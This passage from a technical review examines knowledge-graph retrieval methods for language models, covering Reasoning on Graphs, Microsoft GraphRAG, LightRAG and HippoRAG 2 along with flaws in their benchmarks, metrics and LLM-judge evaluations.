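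The restriction guarantees that a path exists in the graph, but the model still has to pick one relevant to the question, and ChatGPT's accuracy on WebQSP depended on that choice. When a Llama-3.1-8B that had not been fine-tuned wrote the paths under the same restriction, ChatGPT answered only 28.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.3% without any graph. With paths from a fine-tuned model, it answered 92.7% correctly, and even a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters brought it to 87.5%.

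### What these papers mean by "faithful"

Luo, Zhao and colleagues call reasoning faithful if the path the model wrote is in the graph. They report a "faithful reasoning ratio", the share of correct answers that come with such a path. Their system's score of 100% on both test sets is guaranteed, because the prefix tree only lets the model write paths that are in the graph.

The earlier papers use "faithful" more loosely. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, a plan is faithful if the graph contains a chain that fits it, and the experiment on faithfulness measures how many correct answers the retrieved chains reach. Mavromatis and Karypis use the term for how well the model follows the question and uses the right information from the graph, and they illustrate it with two examples.

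None of these definitions requires the facts on the path to be true. The outdated stadium name that misled Think-on-Graph was on a path that existed in Freebase. The definitions also don't require the path to support the answer. Luo, Zhao and colleagues present a question about Niall Ferguson's wife as a success for their system. The system went from Ferguson to a child, Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but the path shows only that the two have a child together. For a person with children from two marriages, the same relations could lead to a former spouse.

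A model can also write a path that exists in the graph without using it to reach the answer. When Luo, Zhao and colleagues lifted the restriction on CWQ, accuracy hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers still came with a real path. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unrestricted model wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa. It then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", which evidently didn't come from that path. Forcing the model to write the true birthplace makes the explanation look better, but doesn't show that the model uses the path to find the answer.

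*Reasoning on Graphs* has a similar case, a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The plan led to two stadiums, Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, through the same relations. The model chose Busch Stadium, the expected answer, and cited the path as its reason, though the path would have justified Roger Dean Stadium equally well. The paper also treats ChatGPT's answer, Sportsman's Park, as a hallucination, although the winning team, the St. Louis Cardinals, did play there in 1946.

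### An audit of the test questions

The stadium question is one of many flawed test questions. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 data sets built on knowledge graphs. Two annotators reviewed each item independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 52% of the WebQSP sample and 49.33% of the CWQ sample correct. The average across all the data sets was 57%.

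The samples were fairly small, 100 questions from WebQSP and 300 from CWQ, so the true rates could be about ten points higher or lower for WebQSP and about six for CWQ. Even at the top of those ranges, more than a third of the questions in each data set would be faulty. About 30 papers on KG-RAG published between 2023 and 2025 used one or both.

The faults were of several kinds:

| Fault | Example | Problem |
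|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?" Official answer: 1984 | Jordan's debut was in 1984, the return in 1995 |
| Outdated answer | "Who is the president of Peru now?" Official answer: Ollanta Humala | Humala left office in 2016 |
| Incomplete answer | Which animals support the British coat of arms? Official answer: lion | The unicorn is missing |
| Ambiguous question | "What does George Wilson do for a living?" | Several athletes and fictional characters have this name |
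| No factual answer | "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" | The answer is a matter of taste |
| Too easy | "In which ocean is the island of Madeira?" | One lookup is enough, and most models know it anyway |

CWQ inherits errors from WebQSP and adds its own. One question asks for the time zone of a place whose time zone is Central Western, and the official answers are three forms of government. Correct answers don't guarantee a useful test. Annotators found 98.67% of the answers in the FreebaseQA data set correct, but GPT-4o could answer 90.39% of the questions without a graph.

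Systems can score above 90% on WebQSP even if only about half of its items are sound, partly because a system can match the official answer to an incomplete or ambiguous item. The official answers also come from Freebase, the graph the systems search, so a system can earn the point with an outdated fact, such as Humala's presidency, while a model that names the current president loses it. Systems trained on these data sets can also learn other quirks of the answers. High scores therefore partly measure agreement with an old database, which favours graph systems over models that answer from memory.

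### A cleaner set of questions

Zhang and colleagues responded with KGQAGen-10k, a set of 10,787 questions about Wikidata. For each question, a program started from an important Wikipedia topic and sampled up to about 15 neighbouring entities. GPT-4.1 then judged whether these facts could support a clear question of at least two hops. If not, it named entities to expand, and the program added their neighbours. Once the facts were sufficient, GPT-4.1 wrote the question, the answer, the few triples needed to support it, and a formal database query.

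The program then ran the query on Wikidata. If the result differed from GPT-4.1's answer, GPT-4o-mini could revise the query up to three times before the program discarded the question. About 30% of the 15,451 candidates failed. This check confirms that the answer matches the query, but the question could still mean something different from the query, so the researchers also reviewed 300 questions by hand and found 289 (96.3%) correct. The topics are uneven, with 42.3% of the questions about the arts and 17.3% about astronomy.

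The table shows accuracy on the new test. A program first compared each reply with the official answer. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the replies that didn't match meant the same thing as the official answer.

| System | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Llama-2-7B | 12.3% |
| Reasoning on Graphs | Llama-2-7B | 27.3% |
| No retrieval | GPT-4o | 54.2% |
| No retrieval | GPT-4.1 | 57.0% |
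| Graph-constrained reasoning | Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o | 59.0% |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4o | 59.9% |
| Plan-on-Graph | GPT-4o | 60.2% |
| Supporting triples supplied | Llama-2-7B | 73.8% |
| Supporting triples supplied | GPT-4o | 84.9% |

The graph systems improved on GPT-4o by only five or six points, while supplying the right triples improved it by almost 31. Llama-2-7B with the right triples also easily beat GPT-4.1 without them. So the facts in the graph were very useful, but the systems often failed to find them. The comparison somewhat favors the graph, because the supplied triples were only those needed for the answer, without the irrelevant facts that a real search returns. We also can't tell from these results how the models of late 2026 would do, either from memory or when searching the graph.

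Some researchers have begun to move away from the old test sets. *UltRAG* (2026) uses KGQAGen-10k and GTSQA, another programmatically checked data set, for its main experiments and reports results on WebQSP and CWQ only in an appendix.

### One name for different scores

Even with perfect questions, published scores may not measure what their names suggest. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared how papers describe their metrics with the code that computes them. Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG both describe Hits@1 as the share of questions on which the top answer is correct, but their code does no ranking and awards the point if the correct answer appears anywhere in the output. Other papers use "accuracy" sometimes for exact matches and sometimes for partial ones.

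Three replies to the Northlight question show how much the rule matters. The Aber, the Linde and the Wess are further invented rivers.

| Reply | Correct answer appears anywhere | First answer is correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Sorn" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "The Tell, the Sorn, the Aber, the Linde, the Wess" | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| "The Tell, not the Sorn" | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The rambling reply has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 33%. A user would learn almost nothing from it, but the loose rule gives it full marks. The rule even gives credit to the last reply, which explicitly rejects the correct answer.

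The difference is large in practice too. When Zhou and colleagues ran Reasoning on Graphs on their own questions, with no facts removed from the graph, it scored 69.5 by the loose rule and 44.0 on F1. Mavromatis and Karypis list the two kinds of hit separately. In their results table, the 85.7% that Luo, Li and colleagues reported on WebQSP is the loose score, and the system's first answer was correct 80.0% of the time. On CWQ, the figures are 62.6% and 57.8%. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, still uses the loose rule, defining Hits@1 by whether the correct answer appears.

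F1 is better for catching rambling replies, but it depends on a sensible list of official answers. One WebQSP question asks for "the book written by Charles Darwin", and its official list has 94 different entries. A reply of only *The Origin of Species* gets an F1 of about 2 out of 100. Exact matching errs in the opposite direction from the loose rule, by rejecting good answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on KGQAGen-10k was 45.3% under exact matching, nine points lower than under the check for meaning.

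### Which results hold up

Small differences between systems on WebQSP and CWQ deserve little trust, especially when the numbers come from different papers, because papers report different scores even for the same baseline. ChatGPT with chain-of-thought prompting and no graph scores 62.2% on WebQSP in *Think-on-Graph*, 73.5% in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* and 75.6% in *Reasoning on Graphs*. Think-on-Graph with ChatGPT scored 76.2%, so its gain ranges from less than one point to 14, depending on the baseline. Luo, Zhao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer each question several times and keep the most consistent answer. This raised its score to 83.5% without any graph, slightly above Think-on-Graph with GPT-4.

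Comparisons within one study are more reliable when the model, the questions and the scoring stay the same, and the finding that graph facts help a small model comes from such comparisons. Retrieved paths raised the F1 of the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B by 21 points on WebQSP and 22 on CWQ, and Reasoning on Graphs more than doubled the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on the cleaner KGQAGen-10k. Some of the gain on the old test sets may still come from reproducing Freebase's errors. For GPT-4o, the best evidence is a gain of five or six points on KGQAGen-10k, much less than the old scores suggested.

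Several kinds of test also give strong evidence that retrieval has to be selective. Random paths hurt results on WebQSP, an untrained path-writer made ChatGPT worse, and the right triples helped every model that received them. GNN-RAG's advantage on multi-hop questions is also plausible, because it was measured with F1 and against systems with the same type of generator. But Zhang and colleagues did not test GNN-RAG, so it is unclear whether it would keep this advantage on better questions. None of these comparisons includes a text search over the same facts, which would be needed to show that the graph itself, and not just access to the information, improved the answers.

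## Microsoft GraphRAG: answering from summaries of a graph extracted from documents

Think-on-Graph and Reasoning on Graphs search curated graphs such as Freebase. Many organizations have only reports, emails and transcripts, so they would first have to extract a graph from these documents. Microsoft GraphRAG, which Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Local to Global*, uses a language model to extract the graph. They designed it for global questions, which are about a whole collection of documents, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" Plain RAG handles such questions badly because no single passage lists the themes of the whole collection. Microsoft GraphRAG therefore summarizes the collection in advance and uses the graph to decide which facts to summarize together.

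### From passages to a graph

The preparation, called indexing, has five steps:

1. A program cuts the documents into passages of 600 tokens, with an overlap of 100 tokens between neighbouring passages.
2. A language model lists the important entities in each passage and the pairs that are clearly related. It writes a short description of each entity and relationship.
3. The program merges entities that have the same name, along with repeated relationships, and the model condenses their descriptions.
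4. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities, and divides those into smaller communities.
5. The model writes a summary of every community.

Shorter passages require more calls to the model, but the model misses less in them. In a sample from HotpotQA, GPT-4 found almost twice as many entity references with 600-token passages as with 2,400-token ones. The system can also show the model the list of entities it extracted and ask whether any are missing. If the model answers yes, the system tells it that it missed many entities and prompts it to continue extracting.

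Each edge in this graph carries a sentence of description instead of a fixed relation such as liesOn or bornIn. According to a passage in one of the paper's examples, Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016, and NeoChip's shares have just started trading. The extracted description is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until it went public. The passage doesn't mention when the ownership ended, so the model inferred that part of the description.

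Entity resolution is also simple. In Edge and colleagues' experiments, the program merged only names that matched exactly, so "Ana Ruiz" and "A. M. Ruiz" would remain two nodes. The researchers consider this a minor problem because duplicates usually end up in the same community, where the model summarizes them together. But duplicates without shared neighbours could easily end up in different communities, for example if one node is linked only to the film and the other only to the birthplace.

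### Dividing the graph into communities

Edge and colleagues use the Leiden algorithm, which looks for a division with many edges inside communities and few between them. A common score for such a division is its modularity,

Q = Σ [ L\_c / m − ( d\_c / 2m )² ],

where the sum runs over the communities. The graph has m edges, and L\_c of them lie inside community c. To get d\_c, one counts the edges at each entity in c and adds up the counts. The first term is therefore the share of edges that lie inside the community, and the second is roughly the share one would expect if edges connected entities at random.

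The algorithm starts with every entity in its own community and moves entities into neighbouring communities when that raises the score. It then splits any community that is poorly connected inside, treats each community as a single node, and repeats these steps.

If the Northlight graph contains only the five triples introduced earlier, the best division puts Northlight, Brask and the Tell in one community, and Ana Ruiz, Orvale and the Sorn in the other. Each community contains two of the five edges, and the edge counts of its entities add up to five. The modularity is 2 × (2/5 − (5/10)²) = 0.3, compared with 0 if all six entities form one community. The edge between the film and its director connects the two communities, so it lies inside neither. A summary of Northlight's community would mention the Tell and might leave out the Sorn. Real communities are much larger, but the example shows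 why community summaries are poorly suited to finding a chain of specific facts.

Running the algorithm again inside each community produces a hierarchy. Edge and colleagues extracted a graph of 8,564 entities and 20,691 relationships from a collection of podcast transcripts. The graph had 34 communities at the top level and 1,310 at the fourth.

To summarize one of the smallest communities, the program gives the model descriptions of the community's entities and relationships, starting with the best-connected entities, until the prompt is full. The least-connected entities come last, so they are the most likely to be left out of a large community's summary. For higher-level communities whose descriptions don't all fit, the program replaces some of the descriptions with summaries of the smaller communities within them.

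### Global and local search

Global search answers a question from all the summaries at one level of the hierarchy. The program shuffles the summaries and divides them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards answers rated 0 and adds the rest to a new prompt, highest-rated first, until the prompt is full. The model then writes the final answer from that prompt.

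The system also has a local search for questions about particular entities. It matches the question to entities in the graph, then retrieves their neighbourhoods and the summaries of the small communities around them (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025, *RAG vs. GraphRAG*). For the Northlight question, it would start from the film and collect the facts about Ana Ruiz and Brask. Local search is a better choice for such questions than global search, which was less accurate than both local search and plain RAG in Han and colleagues' tests on questions with fixed answers.

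The difference in computation is large because global search reads every summary at the chosen level for every question. For the podcasts, it read about 27,000 tokens per question at the top level and 746,000 at the fourth. Lower levels contain more detail, but at the fourth level the model reads almost three-quarters as much text as the transcripts contain.

### LightRAG: a graph without community summaries

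*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) drops the communities and their summaries. It also extracts a graph with a language model, but then writes a short text about each entity and relationship and stores it under search keys. An entity's key is its name, while a relationship can have several keys, including broader themes.

The model extracts specific and thematic keywords from the question. Using embedding similarity, the program matches specific keywords, such as "Northlight", to entities and thematic ones, such as "river geography", to relationships. It adds the immediate neighbours of these matches and passes the stored texts to the generator, along with excerpts from the documents. Ana Ruiz and Brask are immediate neighbours of Northlight but the Sorn is not, so the correct answer would depend on a thematic keyword matching the right relationship.

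LightRAG is also easier to update. It extracts a small graph from each new document and adds the entities and relationships to the existing graph. Microsoft GraphRAG originally had to index the whole collection again, and new documents can change the communities enough to make a large part of the index out of date. According to Microsoft's *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0*, the version released in December 2024 solves this problem with an update command that merges new material into the existing index and recomputes as little as possible.

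### The original test

Global questions have no reference answers, so exact match and F1 can't score them. Edge and colleagues had a language model compare answers instead. They used the podcast transcripts, with about a million tokens, and a collection of news articles with about 1.7 million. From a short description of each collection, a model invented five kinds of users, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, which made 125 questions per collection. One was "How do guests perceive the impact of privacy laws on technology development?"

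For each question, the judge compared two answers on a given criterion and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers ran each comparison five times and averaged the results. They used GPT-4 models, which are now far out of date, and limited every system's prompts to 8,000 tokens.

Besides plain RAG, they tested a global method without a graph, which works like global search but reads the original passages instead of the community summaries. The win rates below are for all the global methods, including this one, against plain RAG.

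| Criterion | Podcasts | News |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness: how fully the answer covers the question | 72–83% | 72–80% |
| Diversity: how varied its perspectives are | 75–82% | 62–71% |

Plain RAG won on directness, which measures how specifically and clearly an answer addresses the question. The researchers had included directness as a check, expecting long and wide-ranging answers to lose. In the paper's example, which asks what public figures appear repeatedly in entertainment articles, plain RAG named Taylor Swift and three others in its first sentence, while Microsoft GraphRAG opened with a general remark about how vast the entertainment industry is. Results were mixed on a fourth criterion, whether the answer helps readers reach an informed judgment.

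Most of the advantage over plain RAG comes from reading the whole collection, not from the graph itself. Community summaries beat the global method without a graph in only 57% of comparisons on comprehensiveness for the podcasts and 64% for the news articles, even at the levels the paper highlights. Answers based on the graph contained about 32 to 34 factual claims on average, compared with about 25 or 26 for plain RAG, but the number did not differ significantly from that of the global method without a graph. The graph does leave the model much less to read, since the top-level podcast summaries contain 97% fewer tokens than the transcripts.

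None of these measures shows whether the answers were true. The judge received the question and the two answers but not the documents, so it could not recognize an invented detail. Counting claims has the same weakness, since a false claim counts as much as a true one.

### A judge that prefers the first answer

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested the judging method by comparing LightRAG with itself. They ran it twice on the same questions and had a language model judge the two sets of answers. A fair judge should favour neither set. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the set whose answers were longer and always came first won 90% of the comparisons. Four other models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4, also favoured that set.

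The researchers then examined three causes separately:

- **Order.** When they swapped the two answers, win rates could change by more than 30 points, because the judge favoured whichever came first. LightRAG's original evaluation had always put its answer before plain RAG's.
- **Length.** Answers averaged about 200 tokens. A difference of 25 tokens was enough to open a gap of more than 50 points between the win rates, even when the content was similar. Adding meaningless words could also improve an answer's chances.
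- **Chance.** They compared plain RAG with another graph system five times on the same questions, after correcting for order and length. Each system won twice, and one trial ended in a tie.

The questions were also a problem. Zeng and colleagues generated some for the first Harry Potter novel in the usual way, from summaries of the beginnings and ends of passages. One, about quantitative methods of predicting box office success, can't be answered from the novel. More than half focused on minor characters from the opening, such as Mr. Dursley.

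### The corrected comparison

To correct for length, Zeng and colleagues had the system with the shorter answer write it again with a target length. If the two answers still differed by more than ten words, a model padded the shorter one without changing its meaning. This worked for 85% of the pairs, and they discarded the rest. The judge scored each pair twice in each order, and equal totals counted as a tie. The researchers repeated the whole comparison 25 times.

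They also used a model and an extracted graph to write 150 new questions. Fifty concern a single entity, fifty a relationship, and fifty a larger part of the graph, found by a walk along at least 50 different edges. The model also received the original text, to limit the effect of extraction errors. Forty volunteers who knew the Harry Potter story rated how well the text could answer a sample of questions. The new type scored 4.40 out of 5, and the old type 2.92.

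LightRAG's advantage disappeared in the corrected test. In its own paper, LightRAG won 66.7% of the time against plain RAG and 56.4% against Microsoft GraphRAG on a collection of agricultural textbooks. After the correction, it won 39.1% and 32.3%. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because the original test didn't allow ties, and in most of the corrected comparisons more than 20% of results were ties. If a fifth of results are ties, two equally good systems win 40% each. LightRAG was therefore roughly level with plain RAG on this collection and clearly behind Microsoft GraphRAG.

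CircleMind's Fast GraphRAG performed best across three collections. It ranks what it retrieves by importance in the graph. Microsoft GraphRAG came second, plain RAG third and LightRAG last. But the differences were small. In their direct comparison, Microsoft GraphRAG's win rate was less than eight points higher than plain RAG's.

On a collection about music, all three graph systems still beat plain RAG on comprehensiveness, even though the answers were now about equally long. Plain RAG did much worse on questions about larger parts of the graph than on questions about single entities or relationships, and the graph systems generally improved relative to it as the collections grew.

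The new test uses questions written from a graph, which may favor systems that retrieve from one. Padding may also make a good short answer worse. Zeng and colleagues replaced diversity, one of the two criteria on which Microsoft GraphRAG had done best, with relevance. They changed both the questions and the judging, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from each. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged all the answers, so a stronger judge might have seen differences that it missed.

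### Does the diversity advantage survive?

The 2026 version of Han and colleagues' study compares Microsoft GraphRAG with plain RAG on summarization tasks from QMSum, which uses meeting transcripts, and ODSum-story, which uses stories. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 judged each pair of summaries in both orders, and diversity was still a criterion.

GPT-4o's judgments depended heavily on the order of the summaries. On the meeting transcripts, it rated local search more comprehensive than plain RAG 97% of the time when the local search summary came first, and 12% when it came second. Order affected GPT-5.4 less, but local search's win rate still fell from 44% to 12% in the same comparison. The table gives the win rates of global search over plain RAG, averaged over both orders.

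| Tasks | Judge | Comprehensiveness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | GPT-4o | 29% | 91% |
| Meetings | GPT-5.4 | 3% | 57% |
| Stories | GPT-4o | 16% | 79% |
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 8% | 54% |

Global search still won on diversity in all four cases, but only narrowly with the better judge. It lost heavily on comprehensiveness, the opposite of Edge and colleagues' result. The tasks probably explain much of this, because most of them are about specific people or events, and the summaries used in global search leave out such details.

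These tasks also come with summaries written by people, so the comparison doesn't depend entirely on a judge. ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with the human one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, plain RAG scored 6.3 on the meetings and 9.8 on the stories, while global search scored 3.2 and 5.5. ROUGE-2 penalizes different wording as well as missing content, so it doesn't measure truth either. But the scores match both judges' finding that plain RAG captured more of what the questions asked for.

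The evidence therefore supports community summaries only for broad questions about a whole collection. Even for those questions, the original win rates are too high to trust, because the judging method favors long answers and its results depend on the order in which the judge reads the answers.

### What indexing costs, and how Microsoft reduced it

Plain RAG needs only an embedding for each passage, but building a graph requires a language model to process the entire collection. Indexing the podcasts took Edge and colleagues 281 minutes with GPT-4 Turbo. Han and colleagues measured 135 seconds for plain RAG on the MultiHop-RAG news articles and 5,560 seconds for Microsoft GraphRAG, about 41 times as long, even with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

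*SIGKDD 2025*, a National University of Singapore page about a cheaper system called KET-RAG, puts the cost of indexing with a typical graph method at $21 for 3.2 megabytes of text and $33,000 for a five-gigabyte legal case. The second figure is roughly the first scaled up by size. Prices depend on the model, but the cost grows with the amount of text. KET-RAG saves money by using the language model only on the passages that connect most of the graph and indexing the others by keyword.

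Questions are expensive too. Zeng and colleagues measured the average consumption per question on their smallest collection:

| System | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 4,213 | 11.6 |
| Fast GraphRAG (CircleMind) | 16,529 | 8.8 |
| LightRAG | 19,650 | 18.3 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 326,200 | 25.8 |

Microsoft GraphRAG used 77 times as many tokens as plain RAG, for a lead of less than eight points.

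Microsoft has since introduced two cheaper methods. One, FastGraphRAG (unrelated to CircleMind's system), avoids using a language model to extract the graph, a step that Microsoft's *Indexing Methods* estimates accounts for about 75% of the indexing cost. Instead, conventional software picks out noun phrases and links any two that occur in the same short passage. A language model still writes the community summaries. The resulting graph is noisier and its edges have no descriptions, so Microsoft recommends FastGraphRAG mainly for global questions, and the original method for people who want to explore the graph itself.

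LazyGraphRAG uses no language model until someone asks a question. It links noun phrases in the same way and finds communities without summarizing them. When a question arrives, a model splits it into three to five smaller ones. For each, the program ranks passages by their similarity to it, as in plain RAG, and then ranks communities by their best passages. A cheap model checks passages from one community after another for relevance, until it reaches a fixed limit or runs out of promising communities. A model then extracts the relevant claims and writes the answer. The graph mainly spreads the search over different parts of the collection.

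According to Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG*, published in November 2024, indexing with this method costs the same as for plain RAG, which is 0.1% of the cost for full GraphRAG. On global questions about news articles, the method's answers were comparable to those of GraphRAG's global search, at less than 1/700 of the cost per question. A language model compared pairs of answers in that test too.

Microsoft Research improved its judging method in *BenchmarkQED* (2025), where GPT-4.1 judges each pair of answers six times, with the answers in both orders, and can declare a tie. LazyGraphRAG won all 96 comparisons with other systems on 200 questions about health news, and all but one of the wins were statistically significant. In another experiment, it also had higher win rates than plain RAG with a million-token prompt, which could hold most of the collection. This is better evidence than the 2024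 test, but it comes from the system's developer, and the published procedure doesn't include a correction for length. In an example Microsoft published with the earlier results, LazyGraphRAG's answer to a question about choosing health insurance is much longer than plain RAG's. Zeng and colleagues found that a far smaller difference in length could decide the winner.

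## HippoRAG 2: using a graph to choose which passages to read

Like Microsoft GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2 extracts a graph from documents, but it uses the graph only to choose passages, which the generator then reads in their original wording. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *From RAG to Memory*. The system's name refers to the hippocampus, which, according to one theory, holds an index of links between memories stored elsewhere in the brain. The researchers wanted to keep the advantage of graphs on multi-hop questions without losing accuracy on simple ones, where earlier graph systems did worse than a good embedding search.

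### A graph that includes the passages

During indexing, a language model extracts triples from each passage. Every subject and object becomes a phrase node, and the relation becomes an edge between them. Each passage also becomes a node, with an edge to every phrase that came from it. Finally, the program adds edges between phrases whose embeddings are very similar. "Ana Ruiz" and "A. M. Ruiz" would remain two nodes, but an edge between them would probably let a graph search get from one to the other.

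For 11,656 passages from MuSiQue, Llama-3.3-70B produced a graph with about 85,000 phrases and 1.4 million edges. About 80% of the edges connect similar phrases, 10% come from extracted triples, and the rest connect passages to their phrases. Indexing took 9.2 million input tokens, compared with 115.5 million for Microsoft GraphRAG on the same passages.

### From the question to the passages

1. An embedding model compares the whole question with every triple, and the program keeps the five best matches.
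2. A language model removes the triples that look irrelevant.
3. The phrases in the remaining triples become starting nodes, weighted by how well their triples matched. Every passage also gets a small starting weight, which is its similarity to the question multiplied by 0.05.
4. An algorithm called personalized PageRank spreads the weight along the edges.
5. The generator receives the five passages with the most weight.

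If the language model rejects all the triples, the system falls back on plain RAG.

One of the paper's examples is "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" The embedding search's top three results were passages on Hort, Horton Park in Minnesota and Hertfordshire, perhaps because the names look alike. HippoRAG 2 matched the question to a triple stating that Hort was born in Montebello, so Montebello became a starting node. The passage on Montebello, which gives the county but never mentions Hort, ranked third in HippoRAG 2's results.

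### Personalized PageRank on the Northlight graph

PageRank is the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. In the personalized version, part of the weight returns to chosen starting nodes in every round, so nodes near them end up with more. The formula is

p = (1 − d)s + dMp,

where

- p is the list of weights of all the nodes, which add up to 1. The p on the right comes from the previous round, and the p on the left is the new one.
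- s is the list of starting weights, which also add up to 1.
- M is a matrix that describes how weight moves. If nodes i and j are connected, the entry in row i and column j is 1 divided by the number of j's neighbours. Otherwise it is 0.
- d is the damping factor, the share of the weight that moves along edges in each round. HippoRAG 2 uses 0.5.

Suppose the graph contains only the five Northlight triples and their passages, and the language model keeps directedBy(Northlight, Ana Ruiz) and bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Orvale). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the passages have no starting weight and all edges are treated alike. Northlight, Ana Ruiz and Orvale then each start with a weight of 1/3.

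Orvale has four neighbours: Ana Ruiz, the Sorn, the passage on Ruiz's birth and the passage on Orvale. In round 1, it passes on half of its weight, or 1/6, in four equal parts. The passage on Orvale therefore receives 1/24, or 4.2%, and so does the Sorn. By round 2, Orvale has 5/24 and the Sorn, which has only two neighbours, has 1/24. The passage on Orvale now receives

1/2 × (5/24 × 1/4 + 1/24 × 1/2) = 7/192, or 3.6%.

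The same calculation for all five passages gives these weights:

| Passage | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz directed Northlight | 0% | 8.3% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Ruiz was born in Orvale | 0% | 8.3% | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Orvale lies on the Sorn | 0% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| The crew worked in Brask | 0% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| The Tell flows through Brask | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

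The passage on Orvale, which plain RAG missed, now ranks third, and the top three passages are the three needed to answer the question. Further rounds barely change the weights.

However, this depends on which triples the system starts from. PageRank treats bornIn and filmedIn alike, because M records only whether two nodes are connected. If the language model keeps only the directedBy triple, the passages on Orvale and the Tell tie at 0.9% after three rounds. If it keeps directedBy and filmedIn, the Tell passage gets 3.9% and the Orvale passage 0.6%, and the top three passages are the same ones plain RAG returned. The bornIn triple is also hard to find in a large graph, because the question doesn't name Ruiz and thousands of other people have birthplaces.

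### Results against a strong embedding model

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared HippoRAG 2 with plain RAG using NV-Embed-v2, a seven-billion-parameter embedding model. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers for both. The test used 1,000 questions each from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA require two or four Wikipedia articles. The researchers measured how much of the needed evidence appeared in the top five passages.

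| Test set | Evidence recall, plain RAG | Evidence recall, HippoRAG 2 | F1, plain RAG | F1, HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 69.7% | 74.7% | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76.5% | 90.4% | 61.5 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | 94.5% | 96.3% | 75.3 | 75.5 |

The graph helped most on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotpotQA, plain RAG already found nearly all the evidence, and the answers hardly improved. On the simple questions in Natural Questions and PopQA, F1 rose by only 1.4 and 0.5 points. These results fit the claim that graphs help mainly with multi-hop questions. But the number of hops can't be the whole explanation, since the gain was smaller on MuSiQue, which has questions of up to four hops, than on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With GPT-4o-mini instead of Llama, the F1 gains were similar, at 3.3 points on MuSiQue, 8.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.1 on HotpotQA.

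The collections were small, at about 6,000 to 12,000 passages each, and contained only the passages that came with the 1,000 questions. A company's archive could be far larger and contain many more misleading connections. The comparison also limited plain RAG to one search per question.

### Which parts of the system matter

The researchers also changed one part of HippoRAG 2 at a time and measured evidence recall again:

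| Version | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.7% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 87.1% |
| Matches names in the question to phrases | 53.8% | 91.2% | 78.8% | 74.6% |
| Matches the whole question to phrases | 44.9% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 59.6% |
| No passage nodes | 63.7% | 90.3% | 88.9% | 81.0% |
| No filtering of triples | 73.0% | 90.7% | 95.4% | 86.4% |

Matching the question to triples improved recall the most. A triple such as bornIn(Erik Hort, Montebello) resembles a question about Hort's birthplace, while the phrase "Montebello" alone doesn't. Passage nodes added about six points to average recall. Filtering the triples added less than one point on average and slightly lowered recall on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

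None of these versions removes PageRank. The best evidence of PageRank's effect comes from an experiment with the first HippoRAG, reported in *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024). Ranking passages only by the phrases that matched the question, without spreading any weight, reduced evidence recall from 51.9% to 41.0% on MuSiQue and from 89.1% to 61.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Giving a little weight to the immediate neighbours of those phrases brought recall on 2WikiMultiHopQA up to 74.7%, still below the full method, and lowered it further on MuSiQue, to 38.5%.

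The 2025 paper also examines 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 missed some of the evidence. In 26 cases, none of the phrases left after filtering came from a needed passage, although in most of these the matches before filtering had included at least one that did. In half of the cases, at least half of the starting phrases came from needed passages, but PageRank still ranked other passages too high. The graph itself was rarely at fault, since the starting nodes' neighbours included phrases from the needed passages in all but two cases.

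### What changed from the first HippoRAG

The 2024 version picked out the names in a question and started PageRank from the matching phrases in its graph. The graph had no passage nodes, so the program scored each passage afterwards by adding up the weights of the phrases in it, counting repeated mentions.

This works well when names convey most of the meaning, as they do in 2WikiMultiHopQA. When rerun with the same models as HippoRAG 2, the first version matched its evidence recall on that test, at 90.4%. But on MuSiQue and HotpotQA it reached only 53.2% and 77.3%, well below plain RAG. In an analysis of 100 errors on MuSiQue, 48% came from relying on names alone. For example, the system extracted only "Windows 8" from "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?" and ignored the browser.

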